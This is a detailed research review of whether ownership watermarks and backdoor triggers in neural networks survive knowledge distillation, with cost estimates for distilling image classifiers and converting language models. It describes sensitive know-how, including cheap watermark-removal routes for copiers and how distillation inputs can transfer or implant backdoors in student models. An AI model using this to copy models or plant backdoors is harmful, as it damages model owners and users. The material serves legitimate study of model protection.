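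### Triggers close to ordinary data

If triggers fail to transfer because they are too far from the distillation inputs, an owner could use closer ones, such as adversarial examples. These lie near the boundaries between classes, which a student has to reproduce fairly well to match the teacher's accuracy. The student could pick up small shifts in those boundaries from the teacher's answers to ordinary images nearby.

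A student that passes the trigger test may have inherited the mark or may just be good at reading digits, because the prearranged answers are also the correct ones. Le Merrer and colleagues declare the mark present if a suspect network makes fewer than 42 errors on 100 triggers. They assume that an innocent network is right on each trigger with probability one half, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.4%. But half of the triggers are images that the owner's network classified correctly even before fine-tuning, and another good network may well do the same. A network that gets all 50 of these right needs only nine of the other 50 to pass. The scheme therefore depends on adversarial examples fooling many different networks, so that innocent ones make enough errors to fail.

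Le Merrer and colleagues considered leaked networks copied bit for bit, rather than distillation, and expected attackers to try fine-tuning and compression. Later schemes designed to survive distillation entangle the triggers with ordinary data during training, so that the network uses the same features for both.

### Distillation inputs that resemble triggers

A copier without suitable data may distil on synthetic images, or on images unrelated to the task, and some of these may resemble the triggers. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared distilling on these images with distilling on ordinary ones, using stamped patterns and other backdoors.

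Their experiment with German road signs is the cleanest comparison because it used two students that differed only in the distillation method and its inputs. Both learned from the same teacher and had the same architecture, which was narrower than the teacher's. The teacher classified 88.1% of ordinary signs correctly and put 98.8% of signs with a small grid in the corner into the target class. The student distilled on ordinary signs scored 89.8% and responded to the grid only 0.3% of the time. The student distilled on synthetic images scored 87.0% and responded to the grid 99.5% of the time.

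The synthetic images came from a generator trained to find inputs on which teacher and student disagree. This is an efficient way to find what the student has not yet learned, which at the start includes the backdoor. An image containing something like the grid produces a large disagreement, so training pushes the generator to make more of them. The copier therefore distills on approximate triggers without knowing that a trigger exists.

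In these CIFAR-10 experiments, the teachers responded to at least 97% of triggered images, but some triggers passed to the student much more easily than others.

| Trigger | Student's response after distillation on ordinary images | After distillation on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Grid in a corner | 4.3% | 96.9% |
| Noise-like watermark pattern | 11.1% | 93.9% |
| Second image blended in | 4.3% | 74.4% |
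| Small square | 9.1% | 37.8% |
| Faint signal across the whole image | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hong and colleagues observe that triggers spread over the whole image mostly failed to transfer, but the noise-like pattern did transfer. It also passed, with a 100% response rate, to students distilled without a generator, on patches cut from a single unrelated photograph. Random patches can look enough like noise to set off the teacher's response.

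The CIFAR-10 students distilled on ordinary images reached only 69% to 79% accuracy, far below their teachers' 90% to 94%, so none of these distillations would count as a successful watermark removal. But low accuracy does not explain why backdoors transfer, because with a different generator, one student came within 4.7 points of its teacher's accuracy and still responded to the noise-like pattern 99.0% of the time.

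Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, showed that distillation inputs can give a student a backdoor that its teacher lacks. Ma added triggers to images that the clean teacher already assigned to the target class, and included them in the distillation inputs. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class.

An owner's stamped trigger can therefore survive when the copier has no ordinary data, which is also when a good copy is hardest to make. Hong and colleagues developed a defence that suppresses suspicious inputs and trains the student to unlearn triggers, which they acknowledge could also remove ownership marks. On the road signs, it reduced the response to the grid from 99.5% to 13.0%, but the student's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 78.4%.

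## Does it matter which architecture the student has?

A student trained from random weights usually loses the watermark even when it has the teacher's exact architecture, so a new architecture may not be the cause when the watermark disappears. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to distil the same teacher into students that differ in as little else as possible. Lukas and colleagues made such a comparison for eleven watermarking schemes in 2021.

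### Eleven schemes, three students

The teachers were a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ResNets are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input. Lukas and colleagues distilled these teachers into three kinds of student:

1. A network with the teacher's architecture and random starting weights.
2. A DenseNet-121 with random starting weights. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.
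3. A ResNet-101 that had already learned to classify a different collection of photographs, and then trained briefly on the teacher's answers.

All three learned from the teacher's answers to its own training images, without the true labels. Five of the schemes were those of Adi, Uchida and Le Merrer, DeepSigns, and noise triggers. These were the other six:

- Content stamps a white square on images of one class and assigns them to another.
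- Unrelated uses triggers from a different domain, in this case handwritten characters.
- DeepMarks hides its message in a layer's weights, much like Uchida's scheme.
- Blackmarks sorts the classes into two groups. Each trigger is an adversarial example that encodes one bit, depending on which group the network's answer belongs to.
- Jia, which other papers call EWE, stamps a small square on images of one class and labels them as a similar class. An extra loss mixes the network's features for stamped images with its features for ordinary ones.
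- DAWN leaves the network itself unmarked. The owner's service gives false answers to 1% or 2% of a customer's queries, and these queries become the trigger set.

In the table, "lost" means that the watermark was removed with an accuracy loss of at most five points. "Disputed" means that the paper's table and text disagree.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10: same architecture | CIFAR-10: DenseNet | CIFAR-10: pre-trained | ImageNet: same architecture | ImageNet: DenseNet | ImageNet: pre-trained |
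|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi, Content, Unrelated, Uchida, DeepMarks, DeepSigns | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Noise | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survived |
| Le Merrer | Lost | Lost | Lost | Survived | Survived | Lost |
| Jia | Survived | Lost | Lost | Survived | Survived | Lost |
| Blackmarks | Disputed | Lost | Lost | Disputed | Survived | Survived |
| DAWN | Survived | Survived | Disputed | Lost | Lost | Lost |

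Training a student from scratch with the teacher's own architecture removed at least eight of the eleven marks on each dataset, so a new architecture could make a difference to at most three. Excluding Blackmarks, we can compare a DenseNet with such a student in 20 cases, and the verdict is the same in 19.

The paper's table and text disagree about Blackmarks, which affects whether the evidence suggests that changing the architecture preserves or removes the mark. According to the table, fresh students with the teacher's architecture lost the mark on both datasets, which would mean that changing the architecture preserved it on ImageNet. According to the text, Blackmarks withstands this kind of student, which would mean that changing the architecture removed it on CIFAR-10. Lukas's doctoral thesis, *Analyzing Threats of Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2024), reprinted both the table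 and the conflicting sentence. The text and table agree that Blackmarks survived in the pre-trained student on ImageNet.

The disagreement over DAWN matters less here. The text says the pre-trained student was free of every mark on CIFAR-10, but also says that only a method designed specifically against DAWN removed DAWN's mark. There is little reason to expect architecture to matter for DAWN, because the student's training data includes DAWN's false answers.

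### The one verdict that changed

The Jia mark survived on CIFAR-10 when the student had the teacher's architecture, but disappeared when the student was a DenseNet. Lukas and colleagues conclude that a copier facing a scheme of this kind can switch architectures. But on ImageNet, both the Jia and the Le Merrer marks survived the same switch. Failure to meet the accuracy condition is unlikely to explain this, since DenseNets met it for eight other schemes.

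The CIFAR-10 result is also less reliable than it looks, because the threshold for the Jia scheme was only 5.2%, so a student would need to match at least 6 of 100 triggers to count as a copy. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same scheme on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student. Over five trials, the students' success rate averaged 15%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. If such rates are roughly normally distributed, about one student in seven would fall below 5.2% without any change of architecture. Lukas and colleagues chose the settings that best resisted each attack, so their students may have had higher rates than this. Still, variation between training runs could by itself explain the change of verdict.

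Even if the change is real, it could be due to model size. The wide ResNet has about 36 million weights and the DenseNet about 7 million, so the student differed from its teacher in capacity as well as in how its layers connect.

### Starting weights and inputs

On ImageNet, three watermarks had different outcomes in the DenseNet and the pre-trained ResNet-101. The Jia and Le Merrer marks survived in the DenseNet but not in the ResNet-101, while the noise mark showed the opposite pattern. Starting weights may therefore matter more than architecture, though pre-trained weights don't always help the copier.

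Lukas and colleagues suggest that the Jia scheme stores its mark in low-level features, such as edge and texture detectors. A fresh student has to learn these from the teacher's answers, but a pre-trained one already has its own, which distillation can leave largely unchanged. This fits the ImageNet results. But on CIFAR-10 the fresh DenseNet also lost the mark, so pre-training can't be the only cause. The pre-trained student was also deeper than the ImageNet teacher and trained for much less time, either of which could have contributed.

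The choice of distillation inputs had a larger effect than either. Five marks (Adi, Content, Unrelated, Noise and Le Merrer) disappeared from students distilled on CIFAR-10 images but survived when Lukas and colleagues distilled the CIFAR-10 teachers on photographs from a different collection. The three white-box marks were still lost. Researchers who change the student's architecture and its inputs together could easily attribute the effect of the inputs to the architecture.

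### Why a smaller student might drop the mark

A student with limited capacity cannot reproduce everything its teacher does. Training reduces the loss on the distillation inputs, so the student first learns whatever lowers that loss most, which on ordinary inputs is the main task. If the watermark changes the teacher's answers to these inputs only slightly, learning it does little to lower a small student's loss.

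A simplified linear example shows how this could work. Suppose a teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs vary along ten independent directions. Nine belong to the task, and each accounts for at least 2% of the variation. The tenth comes from the watermark and accounts for 0.5%. A student that can reproduce only nine directions minimizes its squared error by dropping the tenth, so it loses the watermark and only 0.5% of the variation. A student that can reproduce all ten can inherit the watermark, while one that can reproduce only five loses the watermark and part of the task.

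For only some marks, there may be a range of sizes at which the student is too small to learn the mark but large enough to learn the task. A student of any size will tend to lose an abstract trigger that has no effect on ordinary outputs. If a mark uses the same directions as the task, the student can't drop it without losing accuracy. Capacity should matter most for marks between these extremes, which a large student inherits but a small one can lose while still performing the task.

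*Practical Black-box Watermark Removal via Knowledge Distillation into Compact Models*, a preprint, tests three schemes designed to survive distillation: EWE (the Jia scheme), MEA and SSW. According to the preprint, earlier evaluations typically used students at least as large as the teacher, which made the marks look more secure than they are. Yang and colleagues did use students smaller than their teachers, but the marks they tested would probably have disappeared at any size. The preprint attributes the removal to the student having fewer layers and weights than the teacher, so it cannot preserve the part of the teacher's internal representation that encodes the mark.

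On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the watermark success rate in the compact students was 0% for EWE and for one version of SSW, and 21.8% for the other version. Accuracy dropped by at most 2.5%. These are large effects for a small loss of accuracy, but 21.8% may be too high to count as removal. Mei and colleagues found that unmarked CIFAR-100 networks matched 0.26% of the triggers in that version of SSW. An owner with 100 triggers would therefore expect less than one match from an unmarked network and about 22 from the compact student.

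We need to know what larger students retain to tell how much of the drop is due to size. Mei and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 for both teacher and student. They also distilled SSW-marked teachers into MobileNet-v2, a compact network, using both the true labels and the teacher's soft labels. The SSW-P version starts from pre-trained networks, and SSW-S trains from scratch.

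| Scheme | ResNet-18, soft labels | ResNet-18, hard labels | MobileNet-v2, soft and true labels | Compact student in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE (Jia) | 50.8% | 3.6% | Not tested | 0% |
| SSW-P | 91.2% | 15.4% | 56.6% | 21.8% |
| SSW-S | 92.7% | 34.8% | 45.4% | 0% |

The drop from the first column to the last is consistent with the capacity explanation, but the table can't show how much of the loss came from the student's size. The students in the second column were as large as their teachers, and they still lost much of the mark because they learned from hard labels. For SSW-P, they kept less of it than the preprint's compact students did. The preprint's teachers and training also differed from Mei and colleagues'.

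The MobileNet-v2 results are ambiguous for a related reason. Mei and colleagues attribute the weaker marks to the true labels, which teach the student the task without exposing it to the watermark. This is plausible, but the student's architecture and size also changed. They also describe the two networks as having similar capacities. If so, the result is weak evidence for or against the capacity explanation.

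### Tests that change only the student

Mei and colleagues also ran a more direct test with their own scheme, which trains the teacher against a simulated copy so that the mark will carry over. They distilled a marked ResNet-18 teacher (89.5% accuracy) on CIFAR-10 into four architectures, using the same kind of inputs and soft labels each time.

| Student | Accuracy loss, in points | Watermark success rate |
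|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.7 | 99.9% |
| WRN-16-4, a small wide ResNet | 0.6 | 100.0% |
| MobileViT-s, which combines convolutions and attention | 6.5 | 85.2% |
| ViT-s, a transformer | 18.7 | 80.5% |

The WRN-16-4 has about a quarter as many weights as the ResNet-18, yet it kept the whole mark and was the most accurate student. This is evidence against a general rule that smaller students lose watermarks, although this mark was designed to carry over to students, so a small student was less likely to lose it. The two students with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another directly, lost some of the mark. But they also lost more than five points of accuracy, so neither counts as a successful removal.

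The success rates follow the same order as the accuracies. Attention layers may be poor at carrying this particular mark, but a simpler explanation is that these students copied everything less well, including the mark. Mei and colleagues note that transformers often need larger and better datasets, and conclude that architectural differences do not directly affect their scheme.

A second experiment makes it less likely that a mismatch in architecture is harmful in itself. The teacher was a MobileViT-s trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the best student for both the task and the watermark was a ResNet-18. It matched 96.6% of the triggers, compared with 93.9% for a student with the teacher's architecture, and was five points more accurate than that student. The small wide ResNet matched 89.9% and the ViT-s 86.1%.

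Results for other schemes designed to survive distillation are similar. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting its mark in 39 of 40 students with four architectures other than the teacher's, and *ComMark* (2025) also reports good results across architectures. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers networks that process graphs, such as citation networks, and found that a mismatch between the teacher's and student's architectures makes copying less effective but does not prevent it. A student that copies the teacher's ordinary answers less faithfully may also copy the mark less faithfully.

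There is less evidence about size in language models. In one test in *MarkTune* (2025), a student with the same architecture and size as its teacher kept most of a text watermark, with the detection rate falling from 98.2% to 91.6%. The paper leaves smaller students for future work and notes that a difference in capacity could weaken or strengthen the signal.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

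Existing comparisons don't separate the effects of the student's size, layer type, starting weights and training length. A better experiment would vary these independently while keeping the teacher, the distillation inputs and the kind of labels fixed. For each watermarking scheme, researchers could distil one set of teachers into 18 kinds of student: ResNets, DenseNets and transformers, each in three sizes and with either random or pre-trained starting weights.

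Architectures learn at different speeds, so if every student trains for the same number of steps, some will still be poor copies of the teacher. The researchers should therefore save each student at several points during training and compare students that agree with the teacher equally often on ordinary test images. If the differences between architectures then disappear, how well each student imitates the teacher explains them. If small students still match fewer triggers than large ones with the same type of layers, that would support the capacity explanation. A difference between layer types at equal size and equal agreement would be the best evidence that architecture has an effect of its own.

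The experiment would also need students distilled from unwatermarked teachers, to measure how often each architecture gives the prearranged answers by chance. Its results should include success rates as well as verdicts, since matching one more or one fewer trigger can change a verdict.

Most importantly, the experiment would need more repetitions than usual. Mei and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9 points for the Jia scheme. With that much variation, a test at the 5% level needs about 14 students of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two kinds. For 18 kinds, that is about 250 students per scheme. This is feasible on CIFAR-10, where Lukas and colleagues trained a network in about an hour on a single graphics processor, but far more demanding on ImageNet, where the Jia mark survived the change of architecture.

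## How much computing does the student take?

Distillation means training a whole network, so it usually takes more computing than pruning or fine-tuning a stolen one. How much more depends mainly on the size of the student and the number of passes it makes through the data. Producing the teacher's answers also takes computing. A short formula combines these amounts of computing, so we can compare distillation with training from scratch.

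### A formula for the cost

Suppose the copier has n inputs and trains the student on all of them E times. Let F_t be the computing the teacher needs for one forward pass, which turns a single input into an output, and let F_s be the same for the student. Training the student on one input once takes about 3F_s. After the forward pass, a backward pass calculates how the loss depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's inputs, and each of these two calculations takes about as much computing as the forward pass.

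Training the teacher for E passes therefore costs 3E·n·F_t. During distillation the teacher's weights stay fixed, so it only needs forward passes. If the teacher processes every input again in each pass, the total cost is

E · n · (F_t + 3F_s)

If the copier runs the teacher once on each input and stores the labels, the cost is

n · F_t + 3E · n · F_s

If the student is the same size as its teacher, F_s = F_t. Each input then takes as much compute as four forward passes rather than three, so distillation takes a third more compute than ordinary training over the same number of passes through the data. If the student's forward pass takes a quarter of the compute of the teacher's, each input takes 1 + 3/4 = 1.75 teacher forward passes, so distillation takes 58% of the compute used to train the teacher. The table shows these and other cases, assuming 90 passes through the data.

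| Student's forward cost, relative to the teacher's | Distillation cost, teacher runs in every pass | Distillation cost, labels stored once |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 133% of the teacher's training | 100.4% |
| Two thirds | 100% | 67.0% |
| Half | 83% | 50.4% |
| A quarter | 58% | 25.4% |
| A tenth | 43% | 10.4% |

If the teacher runs in every pass, distillation takes at least a third of the compute used to train the teacher, however small the student is. Storing the teacher's labels removes almost all of the teacher's share of that compute.

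Soft labels for an image classifier take up little space, about 2.6 gigabytes for all of ImageNet at two bytes per probability. However, image classifiers usually train on versions of each picture that are randomly cropped and flipped again on every pass. A copier who stores labels has to either reuse a fixed set of altered versions or accept labels that describe a slightly different picture.

If the copier has only a customer's access, the teacher runs on the owner's machines and the copier pays a fee per query, so the term n·F_t becomes n times that fee. The copier has reason to store the answers, because repeating the queries in every pass would multiply the bill by E.

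### Times and prices for image classifiers

Lukas and colleagues measured running times on a single Tesla P100, a graphics processor (GPU) they rented at $0.43 an hour. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch took about 100 hours and cost $43. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network on the teacher's answers took about 23 hours and cost about $10. On CIFAR-10, training from scratch took an hour, and the pre-trained student took about 40% of that time.

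They don't give a price for training a student from random starting weights, but the formula gives an estimate of $57 and about 133 hours for a ResNet-50 that makes as many passes as its teacher. This fits their finding that methods that train a fresh student take much longer than fine-tuning a pre-trained one.

The formula also helps to explain why the pre-trained student took so little computing. Distilling into a network of the teacher's size takes as much computing per input as four forward passes, compared with three in ordinary training. If all of its layers train, such a student can go through the data only about a sixth as many times in 23 hours as the teacher did in 100, since 0.23 × 3/4 is roughly 0.17. A larger student would go through it even fewer times. So the saving came mainly from going through the data fewer times, which was possible because the student could already recognise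 shapes and textures.

A copier can save computing by choosing a smaller student, making fewer passes, or starting from pre-trained weights so that fewer passes are enough. A copier who does none of these uses at least as much computing as the owner did. Pre-training also takes computing, but somebody else has usually done it already. Lukas and colleagues point out that several public collections offer pre-trained networks for free.

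The $10 run removed nine of the eleven watermarks on ImageNet. When Lukas and colleagues combined it with label smoothing, which mixes each label with a uniform distribution over the classes, it removed all eleven.

These prices date from 2021, when the P100 was already an old model. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for converting language models, reports that its largest conversion cost under $2,000. The reported timings add up to about 540 hours on AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU. This implies a rental price of at most $3.70 an hour, almost nine times that of the P100. At $3.70 an hour, training the ResNet-50 would again cost $43 if the MI300X finished in a little under 12 hours.

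### Does the price deter copiers?

Yan and colleagues regard the computing that distillation needs as a serious drawback. They think people who copy models would rather avoid training altogether, because it usually requires high-end graphics cards. Their own method adds neurons to a stolen network without changing its answers and involves no training, so even a $10 distillation run looks expensive by comparison.

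Lukas and colleagues think the computing required is almost insignificant and unlikely to deter anyone. They object to security claims that assume a copier has limited computing, such as those of Adi and colleagues and of Uchida and colleagues. They argue that imitating a network isn't guaranteed to be computationally hard, and that it was clearly feasible for the classifiers they tested.

Both sides can accept the same figures because they use different comparisons. Yan and colleagues compare the computing needed for distillation with their own method, which requires no training, while Lukas and colleagues compare it with what the copied model is worth to a motivated copier.

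Comparing the student's computing with zero only makes sense for a copier who has the weights. Someone who can only send queries has no network to add neurons to, so the alternatives to distillation are giving up or training a network independently. Even for a copier with the weights, adding neurons is less permanent than distillation, because the owner may be able to undo it.

Other methods that need little computing work against some watermarks but not others. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues could remove DeepSigns, Blackmarks and the trigger set of Adi and colleagues in negligible time, while the Jia and Unrelated schemes took the longest to remove. No single method was the fastest against every scheme. A copier who doesn't know which scheme the owner used may therefore prefer distillation, even though it takes more computing.

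The argument that price deters nobody is convincing for a ResNet-50, but it holds only if the teacher was cheap to train. Suppose a company spent $10 million on computing to train a model. Training a student of the same size from scratch, for as many passes and with the teacher running in each one, would cost $13.3 million. That would put off most copiers, even if the model were worth more to its owner. Distilling an expensive model is cheap only if the copier can use one of the savings described above.

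An, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *NWaaS*, consider copying feasible only if the student comes reasonably close to the teacher's performance and takes less computing to train than a network trained from scratch. This is close to the limit that Yan and colleagues set for removal methods in general. By the formula, a student whose forward pass takes less than two thirds as much computing as the teacher's stays within that limit, even if the teacher runs in every pass. Distillation into such a student still takes more computing than Yan and colleagues' own method.

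This standard makes sense for a copier who could train a network independently, but many lack the labelled data to do so. For them, a student that takes a third more computing than ordinary training may still be worthwhile, because the teacher supplies the labels.

The standard also affects how robust a watermark appears. An and colleagues protect image-generating networks with a mark that leaves the network unchanged and relies on a separately trained key generator and decoder. In four of their 16 experiments, covering style transfer, inpainting, super-resolution and text-to-image generation, copying did not meet their conditions for feasibility, so they did not test the mark on a student. The mark survived in 10 of the other 12. The four exclusions show that copying was difficult or resource-intensive, but they don't show whether the mark would have survived in a copy.

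It is also unclear how they applied the cost condition. Six of the 12 experiments that counted as feasible copied a haze-removal network of about 2,000 weights into a U-Net, a convolutional network that they describe as massive. A student that much larger than its teacher should take far more computing to train than the teacher did. These copies could meet the condition only if the comparison was with something else, such as training the U-Net from scratch.

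### The same estimate for language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6·N·D operations. If the teacher has N_t weights and the student N_s, distillation takes about

D · (2N_t + 6N_s)

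This is the earlier formula with F_t = 2N_t and F_s = 2N_s. It leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which becomes important in long texts.

Language models are usually trained on each piece of text only once or a few times. With a single pass, storing the labels saves no computing, because the teacher has to process every token once either way. The labels are also much larger than those for images. The Qwen models, a widely used family from Alibaba, assign a probability to each of about 150,000 possible tokens at every position, so full soft labels for 500 million tokens would fill about 150 terabytes. Copiers could save space by keeping only the few highest probabilities at each position.

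To convert operations into hours, we need the speed GPUs reach in practice. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports that training a model with one billion weights on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200. That training run took 1.92 × 10²⁰ operations, so the speed was about 230 trillion operations per second per GPU. Training a model with four billion weights on 80 billion tokens took 1,700 GPU-hours, at a speed of about 310 trillion operations per second per GPU.

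Suppose a copier distils a teacher with seven billion weights into a fresh student with one billion, using the same 32 billion tokens.

| | Operations | GPU-hours at the speed of the smaller *LinMix* run |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student without a teacher | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 233 |
| Distilling the student | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 777 |
| Training the teacher on the same text | 13.4 × 10²⁰ | 1,631 |

Distillation takes about half as much computing as training the teacher on the same text, and more than three times as much as training the student alone. Running the teacher accounts for 70% of the computing. At $3.70 an hour, the distillation would cost about $2,900. The teacher's owner would have spent far more, because large models train on trillions of tokens. Most of the copier's saving therefore comes from using less text.

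The teacher's share of the computing grows further when the copier trains only a small part of the student. In an extreme case, *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers* (2026) kept a large model frozen and trained only a small component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. Computing the teacher's targets at only a quarter of the positions made training just 13% faster, because the frozen model's forward pass took up most of each step.

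The formula assumes the text already exists. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher scores every token, which is slower because the student has to produce its tokens one after another. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports two experiments in which this method took 383 and 416 GPU-hours, or 14.8 and 23.1 times as much as fine-tuning on stored answers from the teachers. These ratios are somewhat too high because they leave out the computing used to generate the stored answers. But a copier who tries different settings can reuse those answers in many training runs, which spreads that computing across them.

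Testing different settings can add a lot of computing. The experiments in *LinMix* took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. The formula gives the compute for one successful run, and a copier may need several attempts to get one.

### Converting a transformer instead of starting afresh

Engineers have found a much cheaper way to change a language model's architecture, which is to keep most of the teacher's weights. Their aim is to make models faster. In a transformer, the attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one, so the memory they need grows with the length of the text. Linear-attention and state-space layers keep a summary of fixed size instead. In the simplest version, the summary is a matrix S, which the layer updates and reads at each token t:

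S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

Here k_t, v_t and q_t are vectors that the layer computes from the token, and y_t is the layer's output. Ordinary attention layers compute the same three kinds of vectors, so engineers can initialize the new layers with the attention layers' weights. The rest of the network stays as it was.

The method of Goldstein and colleagues has three training stages. The first trains each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, using 100 million tokens. The second trains the whole student by knowledge distillation on 250 to 700 million tokens. The third trains the student on longer texts without the teacher. The whole process uses less than 0.005% of the teacher's training tokens.

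Converting a model with 7 billion weights took about 7 hours on a machine with eight MI300X GPUs, one with 32 billion took about 33 hours, and one with 72 billion took about 68 hours. The distillation stage for the smallest model took 5.5 hours and used 500 million tokens. The formula gives 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for this stage, or about 180 trillion per second on each GPU. That is close to the speed of the smaller *LinMix* run, so the formula seems to work reasonably well here.

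Earlier conversions needed more text and kept less of the teacher's ability. Goldstein and colleagues compare students with no ordinary attention left by how much of the teacher's advantage over random guessing each one retains. A score of 100% means the student equals its teacher, and a negative score means it does worse than guessing. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

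| Method | Tokens | MMLU | Average of five easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK (2024) | 3–5 billion | −4.7% | 92.4% |
| Mamba in the Llama (2024) | 20 billion | 51.9% | 75.7% |
| Llamba (2025) | 8–12 billion | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| RADLADS (2025) | 0.35–0.7 billion | 92.4% | 101.3% |

The table isn't a controlled comparison, because the models differ in size and have different teachers. MOHAWK's student, for instance, had only 1.3 billion weights. Mamba in the Llama was designed for hybrids, which keep some ordinary attention layers, and its student retained 78.9% on MMLU when half of the attention layers were kept.

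Later work mostly builds hybrids. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, used 2.3 billion tokens to convert Qwen3 models and kept a quarter of the attention layers. The earlier hybrid conversions they list used between 7 billion and 400 billion tokens. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, used about 3 billion tokens on three or four H100 or H200 GPUs. Their method, OPAL, also keeps a quarter of the attention layers, and the student generates two thirds of the tokens.

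Raje and colleagues also tested several published students on harder tasks, including finding facts hidden in long texts and solving mathematics problems. The table gives each student's average score as a percentage of its teacher's.

| Student | Method | Tokens | Common-sense and knowledge tests | Finding facts in long texts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | RADLADS | 0.35–0.7 billion | 97.3% | 0.1% | 21.6% |
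| HypeNet-5B | Chen and colleagues' method | 2.3 billion | 94.4% | 58.0% | 10.9% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Zebra-Llama | 11 billion | 96.8% | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | OPAL | 3 billion | 86.9% | 100.0% | 83.4% |
| OPAL-MiMo | OPAL | 3 billion | 93.7% | 100.7% | 93.4% |

The conversion that takes the least computing looks nearly perfect on the usual tests but almost completely fails to find facts in long texts. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that their students were weaker on long and complex tasks. The amount of computing a conversion takes is therefore of little use as a measure unless we know which abilities the student has kept. OPAL students did much better on the hard tasks, although they lost more on the easy ones.

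More training can close the gap. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion weights, replacing half of the attention layers in the larger one. The larger student scored 3.8 points higher than its source model on reasoning tests. Most of this gain probably came from the extra training rather than the new architecture, because the original transformer scored within about 1% of the student after the same training.

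They used up to 150 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 36 trillion that Qwen3-8B was trained on. But Raje and colleagues note that this approaches the 160 billion that would make the best use of computing when training a model of this size from scratch. By the formula, training eight billion weights on 150 billion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 8,700 GPU-hours at the speed of the smaller *LinMix* run. At $3.70 an hour, that is about $32,000, far less than the cost of training Qwen3-8B but about 150 times the price of a RADLADS conversion of similar size.

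### Does a watermark survive these conversions?

The conversion papers report tests of language ability, speed and memory, but not of watermarks. There seems to be no published test of a model watermark before and after such a conversion. The computing used in these conversions is not a reliable estimate of what removing a watermark would take, because these students inherit so much from their teachers.

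The OPAL student based on Qwen3, for example, has 4.55 billion weights, of which only 1.14 billion are in the new layers. The rest come directly from the teacher, and the new layers also start partly from its attention weights. The unconverted layers keep their size, so the owner's key would still fit a white-box mark in one of them. Later training changes these weights, but marks like Uchida's have survived fine-tuning in image classifiers. Trigger responses might also survive, since the student starts with much of the network that memorised them.

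The inherited weights are also why conversion takes little computing. Goldstein and colleagues believe that most of a model's knowledge is in the layers they leave in place. When they started the new layers from untrained weights instead of the teacher's attention weights, the student was consistently worse, though still surprisingly good. They also mention an early project, from 2020, that distilled a language model into a student trained from scratch, which took a very long time. A copier who wants to avoid inheriting the watermarked weights would lose much of this reduction in computing, and a copier without access to the weights can't use this method.

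A first test would be inexpensive. Goldstein and colleagues have released their code, and converting a seven-billion-weight model takes about 58 GPU-hours, or around $215 at the rate above. Researchers could put a white-box mark and a trigger set into an open model, convert it, and check both marks after each stage.

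## When does the student perform as well as the teacher?

Distillation does not guarantee that the student will perform well. How closely it matches the teacher's performance depends on the inputs the copier uses, how much the student can learn, and how much the teacher's outputs reveal.

### How much data, and of what kind?

Lukas and colleagues measured how a student's accuracy grows with the number of unlabelled images available to the person copying the model. Their teachers scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on ImageNet, so a student needed about 89.2% or 70.5%, respectively, to stay within their limit of a five-point drop in accuracy.

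| Student's starting weights | Images needed on CIFAR-10 | Images needed on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 20,000 (40% of the training set) | At least 500,000 (39%) |
| Pre-trained | About 5,000 (10%) | At least 500,000 (39%) |

On ImageNet, pre-trained weights helped only while the copier had fewer than about 250,000 images, which is too few for either kind of student to succeed. Half a million suitable photographs are a lot to collect, even without labels.

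Photographs from another domain are a poor substitute for images from the teacher's own domain. When Lukas and colleagues distilled on Open Images, a general photo collection, the CIFAR-10 students were accurate enough but kept most of the watermarks. No ImageNet student was highly accurate, probably because many ImageNet classes, such as dog breeds, differ only in fine details that unrelated photographs rarely show.

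A copier with no images can use a generator to make synthetic ones. Hong and colleagues' road-sign student, described earlier, lost only 1.1 points this way, and their best CIFAR-10 student lost 4.7. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) got worse results with a CIFAR-10 teacher whose owner had deliberately made its outputs confusing. With real images, a plain convolutional network reached 82.3% and ShuffleNetV2, a compact network, reached 79.7%. With synthetic images, the plain network fell to 16.4%, while ShuffleNetV2 still reached 70.0%. Data-free distillation can therefore meet the five-point limit on small images, but the result depends heavily on the choice of student. These experiments do not show that it would work on images as varied as ImageNet's.

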